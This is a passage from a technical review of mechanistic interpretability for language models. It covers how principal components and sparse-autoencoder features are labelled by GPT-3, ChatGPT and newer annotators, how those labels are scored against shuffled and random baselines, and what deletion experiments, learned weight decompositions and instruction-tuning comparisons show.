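Geva and colleagues found the task hard even for specialists. The words come without context, and many are fragments or have several meanings. Some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", also take outside knowledge to spot. Geva and colleagues suspect that the students missed concepts for these reasons. One remedy is to show annotators sentences containing the words. For *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), three annotators labelled 279 clusters of words from BERT's last layer and could see the sentences in which the words occurred. A consolidation step then settled their disagreements. A weight decomposition doesn't provide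 such sentences unless someone also runs the model on text.

### GPT-3 and the verifier

To cover more components, Millidge and Black had GPT-3 label the first 30 components of the feed-forward weights in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. Their prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test and included a few worked examples.

GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. If too many of the example lists had a theme, it made up themes for meaningless lists, and if too few did, it answered that no list had one. An example about fire was likely to make it label unrelated lists as fire too. Adding an example sometimes made the answers much worse. Sampling several answers and picking the best did not help, because GPT-3's confidence tended to be just as high when it was wrong.

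They settled on mostly negative examples to counteract invented themes. Their published prompt has two lists with a theme and four without, and some of its answers are debatable. One list consists of very common words and punctuation marks and is labeled "prepositions", but only five of its 15 entries are prepositions. Another includes "total", "complete", "all", "sole" and "unconditional", but the answer given is that the words have no shared meaning.

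In a second prompt, the verifier, GPT-3 was given the word list and the proposed label and asked whether the label was right. This removed many of the invented themes but also some sensible ones. A component counted as interpretable only if it passed both prompts.

By this measure, about 70% to 80% of the components were interpretable, with more in the later layers. The rate did not fall over the first 30 components, and the first component scored about as well as the rest, although it had scored poorly in the hand labelling. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. Part of the reason may be that first components often list frequent words like those in the "prepositions" example, which GPT-3 could label easily. Millidge and Black had no correct answers to check against and sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own.

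### ChatGPT and "Cannot Tell"

Wu and colleagues gave the top 15 words of each component to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a version of ChatGPT from June 2023, and told it to name a single concept as concisely as possible. They told it to answer "Cannot Tell" if it could not fit more than half of the words under one clear concept. This rule requires at least eight of the 15 words to fit, whereas Millidge and Black's standard would require 11 or 12.

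The prompt contains five worked examples, labelled "dates", "abbreviations and acronyms", "perception of reality", "programming languages" and "years" (spelling corrected), and none is labelled "Cannot Tell". Going by Millidge and Black's experience with GPT-3, this should encourage invented labels, and there was no verifier to catch them. However, ChatGPT is a later model, and it answered "Cannot Tell" quite often.

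ChatGPT produced labels at the highest rate for the top 30 components in the second-to-last group of four layers, labeling 91.67% of them, the equivalent of 110 out of 120. The rate was around 60% for the top 300 components in the middle layers. It was lower for lower-ranked components and in the last four layers. LLaMA and Vicuna had nearly the same rates.

Wu and colleagues write that GPT-2 did not show this late decline, and conclude that small and large models behave differently. But Millidge and Black saw a mild decline in the final layers of all three GPT-2 models when GPT-3 did the labelling, so the contrast is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest.

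These rates count every answer except "Cannot Tell", even if it is wrong. Wu and colleagues ran the labelling five times, once with ChatGPT's most probable answer and four times with random sampling. The repeats show how much the labels vary by chance, but they cannot reveal a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

### Reading the lists

Wu and colleagues print 40 word lists from Vicuna's first and last layers as examples of good labelling. Component 44 of the last layer is one of the better examples. Its list starts with "1960s", "1950s" and five other decades, and ChatGPT labelled it "decades". The next five entries are "15-minute", "60-minute", "1440p" and two other strings of digits, and the last three are the years 1965, 1963 and 1946. The label is reasonable, since the seven highest-scoring words are all decades, but it breaks the prompt's rule because seven is less than half of 15.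 "Twentieth-century dates" would cover ten of the words.

ChatGPT's label for component 102 of the same layer, "occupations/jobs", fits worse. Of the 15 words listed, 12 end in "-or". Some of these fit the label, such as "juror", "Surveyor", "investor" and "escritor" (Spanish for "writer"), but others, such as "compressor", "tremor", "flavor" and "scissor", do not. The other three are Dutch, Spanish and Indonesian words unrelated to jobs.

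Several other labels have the same problem. The counts of words that fit a label are rough, because whether a word fits can depend on which language it is read in. For example, "booster" is a noun in English but a verb in French.

| Layer and rank | ChatGPT's label | Words that fit the label | Shared spelling | Words with that spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, 102 | occupations/jobs | 4 or 5 | ends in "-or" | 12 |
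| Last, 71 | verbs in different languages | 7 or 8 | ends in "-en" | 15 |
| Last, 42 | Indonesian words | about 5 | ends in "-u" | 11 |
| First, 133 | verbs | 5 to 7 | ends in "-er" | 14 |

At most one of these labels covers more than half of its list. In all four, ChatGPT seems to have picked up on a few words with a shared meaning and missed the spelling shared by nearly all the words on the list. Elsewhere it correctly recognised "restrictive", "persuasive" and "decisive" as adjectives ending in "-ive". It could also be too specific. It labelled component 75 of the last layer as words containing the syllable "jab", but only "hijab", "jab" and "Abdul-Jabbar" do, while eight of the words contain "ab".

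Shared tokens may partly explain these spelling patterns and the list of words starting with "the". If LLaMA's tokenizer splits "juror" and "tremor" so that both end in the token "or", a better label would be "the token 'or'".

A label can also fit every listed word and still be too specific. The words listed for component 6 of the last layer are CBT, HRV, GnRH, TB, RT, PT and similar strings. ChatGPT labelled them "medical abbreviations", and Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage of machine annotators, because people might not have recognised the medical connection. The label may be right, since "GnRH" (a hormone) is hard to explain otherwise. But almost any two capital letters abbreviate something in medicine, and "short abbreviations in capitals" fits nearly as well. Checking the component's scores for non-medical abbreviations such as "FBI" would help to decide between the two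 labels.

### From label to category

To count kinds of concept, Wu and colleagues passed each label through two more ChatGPT prompts. In one, ChatGPT chose the tasks for which the concept could be useful: daily writing, literary writing, professional writing, solving math problems, coding or translation. It could choose several or none. Wu and colleagues split writing into three kinds because ChatGPT tended to label nearly every concept as suitable for writing, and they later merged the three into one category.

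In the other prompt, ChatGPT assigned the label to one of four linguistic levels. Phonology covers sounds, such as words that rhyme. Morphology covers the structure of words, such as a shared prefix or suffix. Syntax covers grammatical roles, such as "verb", and semantics covers meaning.

Both prompts contain the label but not the words it came from, so ChatGPT cannot correct a bad label at this stage. It reasonably answered "semantic" for the level of "occupations/jobs", and "writing" and "translation" for the tasks. For "words ending in '-or'", it should have answered "morphology". It likewise classed "verbs in different languages" and "Indonesian words" as semantic concepts useful for translation.

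The classification adds errors of its own, even when the label is reasonable. The prompt for linguistic levels has worked examples, and some of ChatGPT's answers contradict them:

| Worked example in the prompt | Level in the example | Label of a Vicuna component | Level ChatGPT assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical abbreviations | semantic | medical abbreviations | morphology |
| related to actions or activities | syntax | words related to actions or activities | semantic |
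| rhyming words | phonology | words related to rhyming | semantic |
| URLs | morphology | URLs and web-related terms | semantic |

ChatGPT can also assign closely related labels to different levels. It put the words containing "jab" under morphology, but it labelled component 73 of the same layer as words ending in "b" and put it under semantics.

About 75% of Vicuna's labels were classified as semantic and 17% as morphological. Most of the errors above move spelling patterns into the semantic category, so the true share of semantic concepts is probably lower. It is hard to say how much lower, because the 40 printed lists are not a random sample. Including the 15 words in the classification prompts and adding an "unclear" category would have been easy improvements.

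### Labels from example texts

Current practice relies less on bare word lists. Feldhus and Kopf compare 16 studies that describe parts of language models. Ten of them describe sparse autoencoder features, and none describes principal components. In 14 of the 16, a language model, usually a version of GPT-4, writes the descriptions, typically from passages that strongly activate the neuron or feature. PRISM departs from this pattern by allowing several descriptions for one feature, which suits polysemantic features. MAPS, a method for attention heads, instead turns a head's weights into a map from words to words and checks it against relations chosen in advance, such as country to capital.

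A label based on texts describes when a feature is active, while a label based on a word list describes what the feature makes the model more likely to write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Either label alone would mislead, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

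Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B:

- In 41% of cases the labels were similar.
- In 23% they described different aspects that made sense in combination.
- In another 23% the label from the word list was a broader version of the label from texts.
- In 13% they had no clear connection.

The comparison included only features whose labels had both passed automatic tests, so disagreement between labels is probably more common among features in general. In those tests, labels from texts usually predicted what activates a feature better, while labels from words usually predicted its effect on the output better. Combinations did best overall.

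By this logic, the labels that Wu and colleagues obtained from output weights describe what a component promotes but not when it does so. To add this information for a component with detector uᵢ, one could collect the passages on which m · uᵢ is most positive and those on which it is most negative, and show the annotator each set next to the words at the corresponding end. This would require running the model on a large collection of text.

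Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a compromise that needs less compute. They amplified a feature while the model processed 32 short random passages and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. This method accounts for the later layers, which a plain vocabulary projection ignores, so it might give better labels for early layers. It still cannot describe a feature that has no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks position.

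### Better lists and newer annotators

Some problems with word lists can be fixed before the annotator sees the lists. For example, long embeddings raise the scores of some words. These are frequent words according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but rare words in Molina's measurements of GPT-2 small. The survey describes a later method by Wu and others that corrects for this by choosing the words that carry the most information about the feature instead of those with the highest raw scores.

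*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) searches for directions that give readable word lists. Its method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and turns it until a few words score far above or below all the rest, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. ROTATE then masks those words and repeats the search, up to 50 times per vector. It also masks "glitch tokens", rare tokens with extreme embeddings that would otherwise pull the search toward them. A language model labels each direction from its top 50 tokens and the texts that match it best.

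When Avrahamy and colleagues merged these labels into a description of the whole neuron, a judge model generally chose the result over descriptions based on the neuron's most activating texts. The advantage was largest on texts that activated the neuron only moderately. On the most activating texts, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that combined such texts with a word list.

PCA picks directions by variance, regardless of whether anyone can name them, so a high rate of labels would be a finding about the model. ROTATE picks directions that have striking word lists, which makes it more useful for describing a neuron but means that tidy lists alone are not evidence about the model. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore rely on other tests, such as removing a direction and checking which inputs still activate the neuron.

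The instructions to the annotator have changed too. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a language model the tokens that activate a feature and those the feature promotes or suppresses. It warns the model that the lists may include unrelated terms and programming jargon, and allows it to ignore tokens that are not coherent. This probably produces cleaner descriptions, but it also makes the model less likely to answer "Cannot Tell" when it should, because it can find a theme in almost any list by discarding the tokens that don't fit.

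*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) gives its annotator, an open model with 24 billion parameters, much more evidence than earlier annotators received. For each cluster of activations, the model receives up to 20 frequent tokens, four sentence contexts and the ten most frequent predictions for the next token, then writes a label of two to six words. A separate prompt classifies each label as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. The paper treats the labels as hypotheses and doesn't use them to find the clusters, but its counts by category depend on them.

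People tend to accept the labels that newer models write. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), human annotators rated 95.8% of the model-written labels as acceptable when the prompts were tailored to the task. But the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and "acceptable" is a lenient standard. Someone glancing at "juror", "investor" and "Surveyor" might well accept "occupations/jobs". Feldhus and Kopf caution that descriptions still depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model, and are often too broad. They also suggest that language models may favour simple concepts such as city names over relations such as subject-verb agreement.

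*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without word lists or example texts. It adds a feature's direction to the residual stream of a Gemma 3 model while the model processes a fixed prompt, and trains the later layers to write the feature's description. After training, the direction is the only information about the feature that the model receives. Descriptions from the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with existing reference labels for 52% of ordinary test features and up to 80% of an easier set. Descriptions from the smallest, with 1 billion, agreed for less than 20% of the ordinary features.

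A principal component is also a direction in the residual stream, so Meng and colleagues' model could in principle label it, with a separate label for each end. But they trained the model on sparse autoencoder features, and a principal component is likely to be broader than most of those. The training labels also came from a language model that had read activating texts, so the trained model may have learned to use the same vocabulary and miss the same patterns.

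## Testing the components and their labels

A label that fits a component's word list is still a hypothesis about the model, and there are several ways to test it. The word list should be more coherent than lists from a matrix without structure. Someone who knows only the label should be able to predict when the component is active or which words it promotes. The component should be at least as easy to label as the neurons it replaces and the features that other methods find. Removing the component should change the model's output in the way the label suggests.

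### Word lists from shuffled matrices

Millidge and Black compared their word lists with lists from random Gaussian matrices, but they did so by eye and reported no counts. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, scored word lists automatically. For each direction in the weights of the small model Pythia 125M, they took the top k tokens, looked them up in BPEmb (a ready-made set of embeddings for word pieces) and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

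I = (1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, scaled to length 1. A list of dog breeds should score higher than a list of unrelated words. The sum also pairs each token with itself, which adds 1/k to every score, so the difference between two scores is more informative than their ratio.

The control was the same procedure run on weight matrices with shuffled entries. For attention, the entries were shuffled within each head. A shuffled matrix contains the same numbers as the trained matrix, so it matches the trained matrix more closely than a Gaussian matrix does.

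| Directions projected onto the vocabulary | Trained | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV matrices, write directions | 0.1164 | 0.0695 | 0.0469 |
| OV matrices, read directions | 0.0745 | 0.0698 | 0.0047 |
| Feed-forward input weights, singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0689 | 0.0056 |
| Feed-forward input weights, single neurons | 0.0864 | 0.0689 | 0.0175 |
| Feed-forward output weights, singular vectors | 0.0728 | 0.0691 | 0.0037 |
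| Feed-forward output weights, single neurons | 0.0796 | 0.0688 | 0.0108 |

The write directions of attention heads do far better than chance. But in the feed-forward layers, single neurons beat chance by about three times as much as singular vectors do. This counts against Millidge and Black's argument that singular directions are a much better unit of analysis than neurons.

The average could hide the best components. Belrose and colleagues plotted the scores for the OV matrices and found that most singular vectors did no better than random, apart from a minority in a long right tail. If the average for the output weights covers all 768 singular vectors and only the first 100 have any theme, those 100 would beat chance by an average of 0.0037 × 768/100, or 0.028, which is more than the average neuron does. But some neurons may also score far above the average neuron, so a fair test would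 compare the 100 largest components with the 100 neurons that have the longest output vectors.

The score also misses some real patterns. Belrose and colleagues found that it usually agreed with human judgement but sometimes failed on syntactically related words and on lists whose theme is clear only from the whole list.

Their results may also contain an error. The trained OV and query-key matrices have identical scores to four decimal places, for both read and write directions and under both projection methods. The shuffled scores all differ. Two different sets of matrices are unlikely to agree four times by chance, so one set of scores is probably a copy of the other. The high score more likely belongs to the OV matrices, since Millidge and Black, and also Molina, found query-key components hard to read.

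The second projection method is the tuned lens. Early layers may not use the same space as the output embeddings, so Belrose and colleagues trained a linear map plus a constant for each layer. They trained it to make predictions from the mapped stream as close as possible to the model's final ones. A direction in the weights can go through the same map before the vocabulary projection.

The tuned lens raised the score of the OV write directions from 0.1164 to 0.1667, but it also raised the score of the shuffled matrices from 0.0695 to 0.1157, so the gap between them barely changed. Belrose and colleagues stress this point. They also write that the gap is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but by their own figures it is smaller for three of the eight kinds of direction, including both rows for the output weights.

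Both methods did poorly in preliminary experiments on larger models, which is a concern for the 7-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues labelled. The same control would be easy to apply there. If ChatGPT were given lists from shuffled weights with the same prompt, the share it labelled would show how many labels to expect from noise.

### Predicting when a component is active

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated a test of whether a label predicts activations. Theirs was the GPT-2 XL study in which only about a third of one percent of the neurons scored 0.8 or more. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version with these steps:

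1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and record the activation of the neuron, component or feature on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask what they have in common.
3. Give GPT-3.5 only this explanation, and ask it to predict the activation on every token of five other high-activation fragments and five random ones.
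4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the score.

Even clear labels can score well below 1. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for an early layer of Pythia-70M, a label about words starting with "w" scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and one about actions scored −0.11.

A high score can be misleading too. Suppose the actual activations are 8, 10, 8, 10 in a top fragment and 0, 2, 0, 2 in a random one. A simulator that predicts 9 for every token of the first and 1 for every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.97, although it predicts none of the variation within either fragment. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post from the same project, describes a real case in which some individual coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout passages full of numbers. The label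 "numeric values" distinguishes those passages from others but does not explain which tokens within them have the highest activations. Learned features did no better than these coordinates on the combined score, but did better on the top fragments alone and on the random fragments alone.

Feldhus and Kopf add that a good score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns instead of the label's quality. Detection tests are easier for the simulator, which only has to predict whether a text would activate the feature. Other tests need no simulator and compare the feature's activations on texts that match the label with its activations on texts that don't. Some of these check whether the label covers only things the feature responds to (purity), and others check whether it covers everything the feature responds to (coverage).

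When a label is precise enough, a short program can test it in place of a language model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied a feature that is active when a word that was earlier followed by "board" appears again, as in "blackboard … black" (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). They wrote a program to find this pattern, and nearly all strong activations of the feature matched it. In a million tokens, the program found 68 cases where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. In these cases "board" was a poor prediction, often because the text made another word more likely. Few labels of principal components are specific enough for such a test, although "decades" and "words ending in '-or'" are.

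Labels based on output weights describe what a component promotes, so a correct one could fail every test based only on the input text. These labels should instead be tested by amplifying the component while the model writes and checking whether words that fit the label become more likely, including words that were not on the original list.

These scores still need to be compared with chance. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 paper by Thomas Heap and colleagues titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". If a method yields labels that pass on an untrained model, passing on a trained model is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

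### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition is a problem for PCA because its components must be perpendicular and can't outnumber the stream's dimensions. Listing both ends of each component doubles the number of labels, but the two ends must point in exactly opposite directions.

Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each text contains exactly one concept, and all three are equally common. The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular components, at most one of which can point along a concept.

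A sparse autoencoder does not have this limit. Cunningham and colleagues use the form

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc

where x is the vector to explain, each row of M is the direction of one feature, c holds the features' activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. In the example, let the three rows of M be the three concept directions and let b be zero. A text with the first concept has x = (1, 0), whose inner products with the rows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. After the ReLU, only the first feature is active, and the reconstruction is exactly (1, 0). The other two concepts work the same way, so the three features can reconstruct all three concepts in a two-dimensional stream with only one feature active at a time.

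### Principal components as a baseline

Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They compared the features with principal components of the same activations, random directions, the stream's own coordinates, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations don't follow a bell curve. All of these methods decompose activations, so the results do not transfer directly to components of weights.

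The simulation score was used to compare 150 directions from each method. In early layers of Pythia-70M, the learned features were far easier to label than the alternatives. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the features were about as easy to label as ICA directions, and in the last layer they were barely better than the baselines. Among the alternatives, ICA scored highest, ahead of PCA.

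A larger number of features cannot fully explain the advantage, because dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored similarly well. The bigger problem may be that PCA ranks directions by variance and ignores skew, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally strong. Across the learned features, the simulation score had a correlation of only 0.02 with the variance of a feature's activations, but 0.20 with their skew.

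However, the comparison may be somewhat unfair to PCA. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero for the random directions and the stream's coordinates, but they describe no such step for the principal components. If a component has a different concept at each end, a single explanation has to cover both. Splitting every component into its two ends before scoring would remove this disadvantage.

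The earlier post applied PCA to the activations of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in Pythia-70M. About the first 30 components tended to be highly interpretable, and later ones were no more interpretable than single neurons. Wu and colleagues kept many more components, 300 per layer, but they used a different model, LLaMA, and decomposed its weights rather than its activations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the causal effects of sparse features and principal components on the indirect-object task, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the name to be predicted. They copied the activations of selected features from one sentence to the other, adding features in order of usefulness, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the first sentence. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, reaching a given closeness took fewer sparse features than principal components, and a smaller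 total change to the residual stream. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity term had no such advantage.

One clear advantage of PCA is that all the principal components together reproduce the activations exactly, while a sparse autoencoder loses part of them. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40. For the same reason, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions on the indirect-object task as close to the target.

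Sparse autoencoders also work on attention layers. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small, using the layer's combined head outputs, and inspected 30 random features per layer. They judged an average of 80% of these readable, from 60% to 97% depending on the layer. They then examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. These mixed roles may be why Molina found a readable theme in only ten of 36 heads of the same model. Kissane and colleagues' study has no PCA baseline, so it does not show how many principal components the same judges would have found readable.

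### Finding a known concept

A concept detector can be much simpler than a sparse autoencoder if the concept is known in advance. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared PCA, sparse autoencoders and several other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Each concept had 72 texts containing it, written by a language model, and 72 negative examples. Each method had to detect the concept in new texts, some of which used the same word in a different sense. It also had to steer the model to write about the concept while still answering the user's question fluently.

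Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection or steering. Simple methods did best at detection, such as the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. PCA and the other methods that edit activations were not competitive with prompting and fine-tuning, except for ReFT-r1, a trained direction that *AxBench* introduced.

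The PCA baseline is a poor guide to principal components in general, because it takes only the positive examples, subtracts their average and uses the first component of what is left. For example, if the positive examples are (−2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and the negative examples are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the concept lies along (0, 1), and the difference in means finds it. But centring the positive examples removes what they share, so PCA returns (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the concept. In practice a concept is stronger on some tokens than on others, so PCA may pick up part of it, but it still finds the direction in which the positive examples vary most.

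*Position* (2025) reviews similar results, including a test on 113 classification tasks, and argues that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Labelled principal components are also meant for discovery, so doing worse than a supervised detector is not a serious objection to them. Their lower simulation score than sparse autoencoders is a serious objection, because both methods start without a list of concepts.

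### Deleting components

The deletion of the fire component from a head in GPT-2 medium lowered the probability of "fire", as the label predicts. But this result is partly built into the method. Deleting σuvᵀ at a position with stream vector x removes

σ (x · u)(v · e)

from the direct contribution to the score of a word with output embedding e, before attention weighting and the final normalisation. Millidge and Black labelled the component "fire" because v · e is large for fire words. The head is in layer 22 of 24, so the later layers have little opportunity to change the outcome. If x · u is positive, deletion will almost certainly make "fire" less likely.

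Unlike the word list, the experiment shows that x · u is positive on a prompt about fire. A stricter test would use many prompts, including some where the label predicts no effect, and would measure related words such as "smoke" even if they ranked low on the list.

Deletion can also exaggerate a component's importance. If x · u is always between 9 and 11, the component carries little information about the text, but deleting it removes a roughly constant vector that later layers may depend on. Belrose and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by replacing a direction's value with its average over a dataset instead of zero. The same replacement would be simple to make for singular vectors.

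Redundancy between layers creates the opposite problem. Belrose and colleagues disabled each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn, letting the stream pass through unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely affected the model's predictions. So deleting a single component from one matrix will rarely change the model's overall behaviour, even if the component's label is accurate, and finding no effect is weak evidence against the label. Deleting components with the same label from many layers at once would be more informative.

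In a larger intervention on single neurons, Belrose and colleagues used word lists to find the neurons whose output vectors promote the most toxic words, and set the activations of the top 20 to zero. The results varied by model. In OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, the share of toxic responses fell from 50% to 43% with plain vocabulary projection and to 39% with the tuned lens, while perplexity hardly changed. In four other small models, including GPT-2 medium, toxicity did not fall by more than 2%. The word lists may have been just as accurate in those models, but they did not identify neurons whose removal alone had much effect on toxicity.

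### Learned weight components

Researchers have recently begun to train weight decompositions instead of computing them with an SVD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, approximate the output of a weight matrix W for an input x as

Wx ≈ Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Component c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and its gate g_c is 1 when the component is active and 0 otherwise. The SVD is the special case in which every gate is always 1, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. Without those restrictions, there can be more components than dimensions. Cao and colleagues used 36,864 components for a single matrix in Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 32 active on each token.

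Their method, ASPD, uses activations as well as weights to define components. A sparse encoder reads the residual stream to set the gates, and training on 2 billion tokens requires it to reconstruct both the stream and the output of the matrix. This ties each component to a feature of the activations. The main competitor, VPD, which Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, learns its components without this tie.

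Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. In the intruder test, a language model received four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

For the editing test, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose one of its features as a target. They then removed from the weights the components that affected the target most, and compared how much the target changed with how much other features changed. The score is relative to removing the same number of random components, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

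| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Intruder found | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Editing, relative to chance | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing, relative to chance | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD does much better than VPD on both tests, but Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on models much larger than the four-layer one its creators used. The edits are also less selective than the table may suggest. In Qwen-3-8B, the change in the target feature was only 0.053 times the change in other features.

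They describe earlier SVD methods as limited in interpretability but do not include an SVD among their baselines, even though computing one for the same three matrices would take only minutes. The results therefore show that learned components can pass tests that few researchers have applied to singular vectors, but they do not show that singular vectors would fail those tests.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 components, and examined the indirect-object task. In inhibition head 8.6, deleting one query component and one key component largely suppressed the attention pattern that the head is known for. Some components were still broader than the task requires, such as one in head 5.5 for "a token that follows a name", where the task needs "the token that follows John". Even a decomposition into hundreds of thousands of components may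 therefore not match the units the model uses in its computation.

### What a single matrix cannot show

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that two transformers can share a weight matrix and yet compute different things. This limits every method that inspects one weight matrix at a time.

The proof prunes a large transformer with random weights, which means setting some of its weights to zero. If the random model is wide enough and has four times as many layers as a chosen target model, with high probability some pruned version of it closely imitates the target. Half of the layers imitate the target's computation, and the other half pass their input along almost unchanged. These pass-through layers can be at any depth. So one can pick any matrix, make its layer a pass-through layer, and prune the rest of the model to imitate either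 of two different targets. The matrix is the same in both pruned models, so its singular vectors and word lists are the same too.

Wen and colleagues also trained small transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets such as "[()]". The natural way to process them is to keep a stack of open brackets, and earlier researchers had seen attention patterns that resemble a stack. Two-layer models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not develop stack-like attention patterns. The attention patterns of models trained from different random starting points differed by 2.20 on average (the sum of squared differences), compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Even a model forced to attend equally to all earlier positions could learn the task almost perfectly.

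Defenders of weight decomposition have several answers. The theorem shows that misleading matrices exist, but it concerns pruned random networks and does not establish how often ordinary training produces such matrices. The experiments use ordinary training, but they measure attention patterns rather than directions in a weight matrix. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to give only the type and depth of each bracket, the variation between runs fell from about 2.2 to 0.24, so some constraints do lead to consistent solutions. Wen and colleagues also accept that readable patterns can emerge, and they see no conflict between their results and research that traces whole circuits.

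A concept label such as "this component promotes words for decades" also makes a narrower claim than the one the theorem rules out. It describes how one direction affects the scores of words, and it can be true whatever the rest of the model computes. The theorem counts against inferring from "this layer has a component for decades" that "the model uses this layer to work with dates". In the proof, the shared matrix sits in a layer that does almost nothing, which anyone would notice if they ran the model and compared that layer's input with its output.

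## Comparing a base and an instruction-tuned model by their labels

Wu and colleagues compared the labels of LLaMA with those of Vicuna, and the labels of Mistral 7B with those of its instruction-tuned version, Mistral-Instruct. They conclude that tuning rotates the knowledge in the feed-forward layers toward the tasks that users ask for. However, no label category changes by more than about two percentage points, and they did not measure any rotation angle.

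### Feed-forward labels

The table gives the share of labels for each task and linguistic level, averaged over ChatGPT's five labelling runs. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models did not really differ.

| Category | LLaMA | Vicuna | p | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.47% | 53.50% | 0.0154 | 54.10% | 53.53% | 0.1953 |
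| Coding | 28.64% | 29.45% | 0.0350 | 29.72% | 31.90% | 0.000014 |
| Math | 5.04% | 5.21% | 0.5193 | 4.75% | 5.31% | 0.0051 |
| Translation | 26.27% | 25.30% | 0.0411 | 24.07% | 23.33% | 0.2351 |
| Phonology | 1.15% | 1.18% | 0.6251 | 0.57% | 0.70% | 0.0670 |
| Morphology | 16.83% | 17.16% | 0.4223 | 19.44% | 19.08% | 0.0648 |
| Syntax | 7.52% | 7.16% | 0.2551 | 5.20% | 5.89% | 0.1450 |
| Semantics | 74.66% | 74.70% | 0.9394 | 74.91% | 74.51% | 0.4163 |

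(The four tasks add up to more than 100% because one label can be useful for several tasks.)

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, Vicuna has more labels for writing and coding than LLaMA and fewer for translation. Mistral-Instruct has more for coding and math than Mistral. Coding is the only category with a significant change in both families. The increase for math is significant only in Mistral, although the paper's introduction lists it among the significant increases without this limit. The share for writing fell slightly in Mistral. Wu and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that the base model was already so good at language modelling that tuning had little to add.

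They take the drop in translation as a sign that Vicuna lost some of its knowledge of other languages. The wording of the labels fits this. They divided the 32 layers into eight groups and listed the label words whose frequency changed most in each. "Foreign-language" was listed as falling in five groups and rising in none. The same lists give less support to the coding result, since "programming" was listed as rising in three groups and falling in four.

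Instruction tuning doesn't significantly change the linguistic levels of the labels in either family. In both LLaMA, before tuning, and Vicuna, after it, labels about meaning are most common in the middle layers and labels about word structure are most common near the two ends. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the last layers store words in something like a prefix tree, where words that begin alike share a path.

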